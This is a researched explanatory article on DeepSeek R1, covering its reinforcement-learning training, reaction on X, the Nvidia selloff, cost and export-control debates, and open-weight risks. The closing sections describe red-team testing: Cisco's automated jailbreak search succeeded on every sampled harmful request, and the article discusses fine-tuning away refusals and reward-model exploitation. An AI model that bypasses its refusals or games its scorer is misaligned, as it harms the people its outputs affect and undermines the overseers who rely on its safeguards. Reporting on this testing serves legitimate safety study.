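# DeepSeek R1 on X in January 2025 and the US–China AI race

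## What was DeepSeek R1, and what happened on X and in the markets?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware could run and modify it. The best-known reasoning model until then was o1, which the American company OpenAI keeps on its own servers. R1 came close to o1 on several public tests at a fraction of the price, and it came from China, where the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips since 2022. Within a week R1 dominated discussion of AI on X (formerly Twitter). On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss on record for any company. People drew conclusions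 from R1 about the cost of building AI, the US chip restrictions, the safety of open weights, and how far competition with China should drive American policy.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng founded both. High-Flyer had for years been stockpiling graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, according to a Wired report cited in the BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry and dents America's swagger*. Specialists already knew DeepSeek. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, reminded readers on X that he had written about its research in May 2024 and had bet on a Chinese replication of o1 within three months of its release.

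### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which reduces the computing needed per token. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, V3 learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens.

R1 added reinforcement learning, training that rewards outputs judged good. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first applied it to the pretrained V3 without worked examples and called the result R1-Zero. At each training step, the model received 32 questions from mathematics, coding and logic and wrote 16 answers to each. A program with fixed rules then scored every answer, comparing the final result with the known one for mathematics problems and running tests for coding problems.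 It also rewarded answers that put the reasoning between the prescribed tags, but it did not score the content of the reasoning.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, grades each answer on a curve. Its "advantage" is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose, leaving the tags aside, that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, with a limit on how far one update can move the model and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already answers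 some hard questions correctly, at least occasionally.

V3 was good enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's chain of thought (its written intermediate steps) grew much longer, and it began to stop, write "wait" and recheck its work. Guo and colleagues present these habits as emerging from the rewards alone. They also acknowledge that V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so reinforcement learning had plausible attempts to select from. Dibya Ghosh, a machine-learning researcher, said he had spent six months on much the same set-up two years earlier, when the models were not yet capable enough.

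R1-Zero was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one answer. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek used a longer recipe:

1. It trained the pretrained V3 on several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This cost a little accuracy.
3. It used the resulting model to answer a large pool of questions and kept about 600,000 correct and legible answers. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and trained on the whole set.
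4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, in which separate models scored general answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked teaching the model to exploit the scorer.

DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation, and published those too.

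| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
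| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

These are DeepSeek's own published scores. The company had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and took o1's results from official reports, so gaps of a point or less between the last two columns mean little. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was clearly behind it on factual recall. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on blind votes by users, once the ranking corrected for writing style.

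### 20 to 31 January 2025

Investors did not seem to notice the release. On Wednesday 22 January American AI stocks rallied after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. That day Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that people should take Chinese developments "very, very seriously".

Posts about R1 on X grew more intense towards the weekend. On Friday 24 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had seen and, because it was open, a gift to the world. The same day, the entrepreneur Neal Khosla claimed on X, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek was a Chinese state "psyop" with faked costs. That afternoon Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn who had worked as an investment analyst, began a 12,000-word essay on why Nvidia's stock would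 fall.

Ordinary users came to R1 through DeepSeek's app, which the company released on 11 January. Over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, it passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The app showed the full chain of thought, which OpenAI hid. On Sunday the 26th, Andreessen posted: "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." Newspapers repeated the line throughout Monday. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reproduced the post before American markets opened and explained the reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957.

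Markets fell on Monday 27 January. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote on X that the race would be very competitive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted little on X until very late in the day, when he called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price". He promised much better models, said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and added that computing power mattered more than ever. Nvidia's shares recovered part of Monday's loss on Tuesday. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model.

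Some of this took place outside X. Nadella's best-known comment on the selloff appeared on LinkedIn, as did the reaction of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, made his much-repeated claim that DeepSeek had a secret stock of chips on CNBC. The record of X itself consists largely of prominent posts that newsletter writers collected at the time, so it is good evidence of what well-known accounts argued but not of how many people agreed with them.

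### The selloff in figures

Reports differ slightly on Nvidia's loss. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* put it at just under 17%, or $593 billion, while *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) put it at 16.86%, or $589 billion. Nvidia had closed at $142.62 on Friday, and the Monday close of $118.58 reported in NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* gives the 16.86% drop. The $593 billion figure fits a close about 16 cents lower, which across some 24.5 billion shares accounts for the $4 billion difference. By either figure, the loss was more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

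The daily changes in the table come from the Hawaii Tribune-Herald and Nukta's *US tech shares recover some losses from steep DeepSeek selloff*, and Apple's Monday gain comes from Morningstar's *AI stock rout*.

| | Monday 27 January | Tuesday 28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17% | +8.9% |
| Broadcom (chips) | −17.4% | +2.6% |
| Marvell (chips) | −19.1% | +3.5% |
| Oracle (data centres) | −13.8% | +3.6% |
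| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.2% | +1.1% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | +2.9% |
| Apple | +3.3% | +3.7% |

Electricity producers had some of the steepest falls. Good (2025), reporting for S&P Global, wrote that Vistra fell more than 28%, Talen Energy 21.6% and Constellation Energy nearly 21%. Chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI lost more than $1 trillion in total that Monday. Small investors bought a record net $562 million of Nvidia shares while the price was falling. Nvidia closed at $128.99 on Tuesday, recovering a little over two fifths of its loss.

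### Why did Nvidia fall?

Most reports said that cheap training means fewer chips. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million, a figure that covers only part of what it spent. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that day that if others could do the same, the world might need fewer chips, less new power generation and fewer large data centres. The losses fit this explanation well, since investors sold shares in the companies that supply computing and the companies that power it, but mostly spared those that buy it. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, noted that even a Texas land company whose shares had doubled on hopes of a data-centre boom was down over 11%. Palantir, which sells software, had been the best performer of 2024 in the S&P 500, yet by mid-afternoon it was down only 7%. If investors had just been selling whatever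 had risen most, Palantir should have done much worse.

The timing is harder to explain, because V3 had been public for a month and R1 for a week. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* based its doubts mainly on this timing. It added that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek's success was not obviously bad news for Nvidia.

Over that weekend, though, the app reached first place and Emanuel's essay spread. According to a MarketWatch article excerpted in Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, the essay had 35 readers on its first day. Then the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers on X. Emanuel's case went beyond DeepSeek. Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, summarised the four Nvidia advantages that Emanuel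 thought rivals could wear down: reliable Linux drivers, the CUDA software that most AI developers use, fast connections between chips, and profits that pay for further research. But the claim that spread was about DeepSeek. The Felder Report quoted Emanuel's estimate that it had matched other models at about 1/45th of the computing cost, from which he inferred that the whole industry had bought too much hardware. The essay gave professional investors a reason to sell, in terms they used themselves, while the app had their attention. How many of them sold because of it is unknown.

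Two other explanations were political. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as Roon suggested that traders now expected harsher limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suspected on X that people with political access had sold early because they knew Trump would threaten tariffs on chips from Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's processors. Trump made that threat late on Monday, after the fall. Yudkowsky argued that the US securities regulator had no reason to exist if it could not find out who had sold on that knowledge.

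The price movements count against his view. Nvidia barely moved overnight after the threat became public, which, as Roon pointed out, could mean that insiders had already pushed the price down. But the stock then rose almost 9% on Tuesday, with the threat still in place. Trump had also floated such tariffs before. Neither tariffs nor export limits explain why Vistra lost more than a quarter of its value, or why TSMC, the company most exposed to a tariff on Taiwanese chips, fell about 12%, less than Nvidia.

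Momentum probably made the fall larger. Nvidia's shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, and before the selloff they traded at nearly 60 times earnings, against 22 for the S&P 500. Some holders had bought with borrowed money, and a sharp drop forces them to sell. This helps explain the size of the fall and the quick partial recovery, but not which stocks fell. Fear about chip demand is still the best explanation for that.

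That fear may not have been justified. On the Monday, Nadella began a LinkedIn post with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI use would skyrocket as it became cheaper. Rogelberg (2025), in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*, traced the idea to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each unit of work. If the computing needed for each answer falls to a tenth, total demand for computing rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. One objection on X was that efficient models might end up running on laptops, without a data centre.

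R1 itself was far too large to run on a laptop, and a reasoning model uses extra computing on every answer because it writes so much before reaching it. Nvidia made this point in a statement praising R1 as a perfect example of "Test Time Scaling", which means getting better answers by computing longer. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor also expected the industry to want "more compute, not less", and advised clients to buy. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, found similar views at Jefferies, Mizuho and Raymond James. Banks that follow technology stocks have reasons to be optimistic about them, but this time they were right about demand.

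Nvidia's revenue exceeded $210 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, up from about $130 billion the year before. Meta, one of its largest customers, planned capital spending of $60–65 billion for 2025 when R1 appeared, and a year later it planned at least $115 billion for 2026. So the prediction that cheap training would shrink the chip market was wrong. This growth is only limited evidence for the Jevons paradox, because the large AI companies were already planning bigger models and data centres before R1, and their spending might have grown as fast without it.

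## Did R1 cost $6 million, and did it show that chip export controls had failed?

The $6 million that alarmed investors was the cost of one training run for V3, not R1. DeepSeek calculated the figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2. The run used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US rules, with slower connections between chips.

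| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek wrote directly below this sum that it excludes the cost of earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change one component to see what it contributes. The sum also excludes salaries.

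DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of the R1 stage in September 2025, when the journal Nature published *DeepSeek-R1*. Training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, training R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, and preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour:

(512 × 198) + (512 × 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours ≈ $294,000

Some headlines gave this as the whole cost of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that it comes on top of the cost of V3, which rounds to $6 million. Together they total about $5.9 million.

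People who called the costs fake doubted the number of hours. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, checked that number from outside the company. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek's chips could in theory have done more than four times as many in the run's 55 days, so the run used 23% of their capacity. That share is unremarkable, and Epoch AI thought the run looked, if anything, expensive for a model of this design.

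V3 did use far less computing than its American rivals. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite using 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3, on the better H100 chip. Epoch AI attributed V3's lead over a smaller Llama model to newer methods, and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its computing use. Epoch's estimate for the R1 stage, about $1 million, was about three times too high. It was that close partly by luck, because Epoch had assumed 128 times as many answers per training step as DeepSeek later described.

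### The hidden chips

Alexandr Wang claimed on CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of US export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Elon Musk, who owns X and the AI company xAI, replied "Obviously". Teortaxes, a pseudonymous X account that follows DeepSeek closely, called the claim a conspiracy theory and predicted that technically literate people would come to see those who spread it as frauds.

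In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. Most of the rest were presumably H20s, a version for China that was weaker in training but that Nvidia could still legally sell there. DeepSeek shared all of the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. On this estimate, Wang had the right total, but only about a fifth of the chips were H100s, as he had claimed they all were.

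Those 10,000 H100s would still be a serious matter, because the United States had never allowed their sale to China. The paper in Nature did not settle whether they exist. In it, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained R1 on H800s and had used older A100s for preparatory work on a smaller model. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before restrictions on them took effect. So there is good evidence that R1 was trained on legally sold chips, but no evidence either way about what else DeepSeek owned.

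The number of chips DeepSeek owned could not confirm or refute the $5.576 million figure, though much of the argument on X assumed it could. A company can own 50,000 chips and still train a model on 2,048 of them in two months. Dean Ball wrote on X that the figure was almost surely a marginal cost that excluded the cluster and the staff. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, noted that the V3 report had 139 technical authors and estimated that DeepSeek's operations cost $500 million or more a year.

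| What the figure covers | Amount | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.576 million | DeepSeek |
| The R1 stage | $294,000 | DeepSeek |
| A year of DeepSeek's operations | $500 million to over $1 billion | Lambert |
| DeepSeek's servers | about $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |
| Operating those servers | $944 million | Patel and colleagues |

People who said DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions were comparing the first row of this table with those companies' whole budgets. R1's price also misled people. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. Epoch AI thought most of that difference was OpenAI's profit margin, and Patel and colleagues noted that Google already sold a comparable reasoning model for less than R1.

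### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, addressed both the cost and the export controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days after the selloff. He began with scaling, the tendency of models to improve fairly regularly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

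Better methods and hardware also keep lowering the cost of any given level. If a company finds a way to train twice as efficiently, it can have the 40% model for $5 million. But Amodei wrote that companies usually put the saving into a better model, because more capable models are worth so much. He guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year. (His team's paper of 2020 had found 1.68-fold, counting better algorithms alone.)

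He used this to estimate what V3 should have cost. A year of ordinary progress would make a model of the same quality three to four times cheaper. V3 was also worse than the leading American models, by a factor of about two in his judgement, so he expected it to be about eight times cheaper (4 × 2) than American models from a year before. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

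Amodei's own numbers support a slightly weaker claim. An eightfold saving that ends at $5.6 million starts from about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper and missed the trend, and if it cost $60 million, V3 beat it. The eightfold figure assumes a full year of falling costs, but Amodei also described V3 as matching American models 7 to 10 months older. Over that time, a fourfold annual fall gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 after doubling, which puts V3 on trend if Sonnet cost $25–35 million. These estimates depend on two guesses, the fourfold rate and the factor of two, and on Sonnet's cost, which only Anthropic knows. V3 was probably close to the trend and certainly not a thousandfold breakthrough.

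R1 impressed Amodei less than V3 did. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for R1 falls within that range. Because of these gains, he thought, several companies with a good pretrained model could afford to match o1 for a short time. He expected that to end as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

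The rest of the essay is about chips. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he thought China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and perhaps take a lasting lead. If China couldn't get them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. The United States and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can eventually help build better ones. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

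Amodei argued that DeepSeek's mix of chips showed the export controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would have had only H100s. Any H100s it did have must have been smuggled. The H800s were legal to export to China until the United States banned them in October 2023. The H20 was still legal, and he wanted it banned too. In a footnote, he corrected his earlier claim in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, since the reports he relied on described a mix of Hopper chips.

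Amodei has an obvious commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and the policy he recommends would handicap it. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up his offer as life under all-powerful American-owned AI instead of Chinese-owned AI. A reader commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the organisers of a well-known reasoning test considered more important than R1. His interest is a reason to check what he wrote. The claims that outsiders can check, about the cost of the R1 stage and continued spending, have held up well.

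Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supported the controls and the H20 ban but objected to the essay on different grounds. He read it as a call to race for a decisive advantage through self-improving AI, from a company founded to make AI safe. Amodei did not use those words, and he said he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI. But in the better of the two worlds he described, the United States may turn self-improving AI into a lasting lead, so the charge is fair in substance. Mowshowitz also doubted that the world would divide neatly between two countries, since several American companies were competing with each other and none was obviously under government control.

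### Had the controls failed?

The best argument that the controls had failed starts with the H800, whose fast links carry about 100 gigabytes a second, against 225 for the H100. V3 consists largely of specialised sub-networks, 256 per layer, spread over many chips. Eight of them process each token in every layer, so the chips exchange data constantly. Epoch AI roughly estimates that one part of this traffic would have taken 11 days over the slower network between machines, and that all of it could have taken longer than the 55-day training run. DeepSeek wrote software that sent data while the chips were calculating, and arranged the sub-networks so that most traffic stayed on the fast links. On this view, American rules pushed a talented team to use its chips more efficiently, and the team then published its methods for everyone in China to use.

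Critics of the controls can also argue that companies get around them. Nvidia designed two chips to fit just inside the rules and, according to Patel and colleagues, made over a million of one of them, the H20, in nine months. Smugglers may also have supplied banned chips. A ban that worked would guarantee Chinese chipmakers a home market and give DeepSeek's engineers a reason to make Chinese chips usable.

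Supporters of the controls answered each of these objections. Roon argued on X that more efficient methods most help whoever has the most computing power, and American companies could read DeepSeek's papers too. Amodei doubted that the controls had been the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. On smuggling, he replied that a company could hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. Mowshowitz thought China was already developing its own chips as fast as it could and would not slow down if Nvidia sold it more.

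Supporters of the controls could also quote Liang Wenfeng. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in 2024; the problem was the bans on advanced chips. If chips were DeepSeek's main constraint, the controls were having some effect. But Amodei had written that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, which suggests that the controls had done little so far. Samuel Hammond, an economist who favours the controls, argued that they were barely one chip generation old and would become a real constraint in 2025 and 2026.

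R1 was therefore a poor test of the export controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had sold legally under the first version of the rules. It shows that those rules had a large gap, but it doesn't show that the tighter rules of October 2023 would fail. Ball, a sceptic of the controls, also saw no sign in R1 that they were failing. R1 does disprove the stronger hope that controls could keep China from building near-frontier models at all.

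### Chips and models since then

Mowshowitz had expected DeepSeek to release both V4 and R2 in 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 that year but did not release V4 until April 2026, sixteen months after V3. A chip shortage would explain the delay, though other explanations are possible. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

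How far China trailed the US after V4 depends on the measure. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and counts how many months later Chinese models reach a given American level. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did much the same for V4 with its own set of tests. Others compare scores directly, including Stanford's AI Index, as described in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence, whose figures appear in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, also gives a percentage.

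| Estimate | Date | China's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | about 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. When two models both get nearly everything right, the difference in their scores is small. In CAISI's results, V4 scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 100%. On an unpublished test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about two months behind. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and the unpublished ones are hard to train for, so eight months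 is the more believable figure for V4.

It is also close to where DeepSeek stood in January 2025, when Epoch AI put it about six months behind and Amodei put it 7 to 10 months behind. So the controls have not stopped China or clearly widened the gap, although Hammond expected the gap to have widened by now. China might have caught up without the controls, but comparing models cannot show whether it would have. More recent opinion is also divided. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months and gave the export controls as one cause.

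DeepSeek's cost advantage has shrunk, as Amodei predicted. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, whereas o1's price had been 27 times R1's.

Whether China can get millions of chips now depends mostly on Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team used 1,000 of them in June 2026 to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). But post-training is usually a small part of training a model, and it took only 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng 2026) reported that Chinese chips ran finished models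 well but that their makers were struggling with training.

Huawei also has trouble making enough good chips. Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of its processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so it sells the weaker ones as lower-grade versions. They still expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek reportedly plans to start pretraining its next leading model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT no earlier than the end of 2026. *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explained that the individual chip is less of a problem than keeping 10,000 of them communicating and recovering from faults, and expected no results before 2027.

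## How dangerous was it to release R1's weights?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it, cut off a user or shut it down. DeepSeek gave up that control over R1 when it published the weights. People who downloaded them could keep them permanently and train the model further, including to stop it refusing requests. DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* that such training could undo the model's safety protections. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* blamed DeepSeek's design for letting users alter the safeguards, but users can do this with any open-weight model, including Meta's Llama.

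R1 could also make other models more capable. DeepSeek's six distilled models learned to reason from about 800,000 examples used in R1's training, and the smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. Far fewer examples may be enough, as Alex Dimakis, a computer scientist, said that 17,000 had sufficed in his test to beat o1-preview, an early version of o1. Mowshowitz concluded that anyone who published an ordinary open model was now, in effect, publishing a reasoning model too.

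Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works much better when those outputs include the chain of thought. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that some companies hid their models' chains of thought for that reason. Once R1's weights were public, nobody could stop people from using the model to generate training examples.

### The argument on X

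DeepSeek wanted to go much further than R1. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted its stated aim, to "make open-source AGI a reality for everyone". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. Mowshowitz objected to this aim more than to R1, which he used for a large share of his own questions. He expected AI more capable than people to be very hard to control even without an open release. If everyone had a copy, people could neither withdraw it nor collectively limit what the copies did. He could find no plan at DeepSeek for making this end well, and he thought open-source AGI would probably get everyone killed.

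Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, asked on X whether DeepSeek had any safety researchers. According to Mowshowitz, the replies were full of people swearing at McAleer for asking and insisting that open source was the only safety plan anyone needed. Another poster, Prakesh, said he once had to explain what an "AI doomer" was to someone who had interned at DeepSeek. Mowshowitz's account is a critic's summary and Prakesh's is a second-hand story, so neither is much evidence of how DeepSeek approached safety.

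In December 2024, a month before R1, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The summary of China AI Industry Alliance (2024) lists safety teams, rigorous testing of models, data protection and more openness. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the text with the commitments that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul that May. The Chinese version has a line on safety measures for open-source projects, but it lacks the red lines central to the Seoul version. Companies that set red lines decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous and what they will do if a model reaches them. DeepSeek had therefore not said at what point it would keep a model's weights private. Mowshowitz was glad that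 DeepSeek had signed but thought the document committed the company to very little.

Liang had told an interviewer that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models, because it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first. Mowshowitz noticed the word "first" and suspected that the policy would change once the ecosystem existed. He also doubted that the Chinese government would let DeepSeek keep giving away models it could not control. Neither suspicion has proved right so far, since DeepSeek published V4's weights too.

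A government could still restrict a model after its release. One argument on X was that a ban on hosting it would stop nearly all companies and laboratories, and most individuals, from using it. Mowshowitz agreed that the effect would be large, but he did not want such a ban on R1 and did not think it would stop determined people.

### The case for publishing

Publication lets outsiders check a company's work. Epoch AI could test DeepSeek's cost figures because DeepSeek had described the training run, and the US government could test R1 without asking DeepSeek for access. But a model's weights are, as Amodei put it, "just a bunch of numbers", which makes them harder to check than open-source software, which people can read line by line for faults.

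Other supporters cared more about power, and thought that if very capable AI was coming anyway, it was safer for many people to have it than for a few companies or governments to control it. Roon replied that free weights give power to whoever has the most compute. Amodei asked how a flash drive with weights on it would help someone resist an autocracy that owned the biggest clusters. Both worked for companies that sell access to closed models, but they were right that large-scale use depends on chips. Their replies are weaker against the more modest claim that a university or small company with its own copy of R1 no longer depends on what OpenAI chooses to sell.

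Hardly anyone objected to R1's visible reasoning. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought it made people trust the model more, and the writer Nabeel Qureshi said it let them notice sooner when R1 had misunderstood a question. Researchers could also study it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared R1's chains of thought with published examples from o1-preview and found that both relied heavily on "wait" and "alternatively" when correcting themselves. But DeepSeek could have shown the reasoning in its app and kept the weights private, so these benefits are not much of a reason to publish the weights.

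A simpler defence is that R1 wasn't capable enough to do much harm. Amodei, who wanted to keep chips from DeepSeek, largely agreed. He told ChinaTalk that open weights were fine up to a certain scale, and that a model's power mattered far more than whether its weights were public.

### Would R1 help someone do harm?

Most tests of R1 measured whether it would answer harmful requests, which is easier to test than whether its answers would help anyone do harm. At the end of January 2025, Cisco published a test of the original R1 that it ran with the University of Pennsylvania. The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and used a program to search for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's refusals. The program found a jailbreak for every request, and the whole test cost less than $50.

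Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. Attacks succeeded on 48 of 50 requests, or 96%, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*, compared with all 50 for R1. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, at 26%, and SecurityWeek reported rates between 36% and 96% for the other models. Cisco, which sells protective software for AI, suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safety, but its test could not show whether they had.

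DeepSeek's own tests, reported in its Nature paper, offer some support for that suspicion. The company wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on more than 95% of a sample.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
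| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

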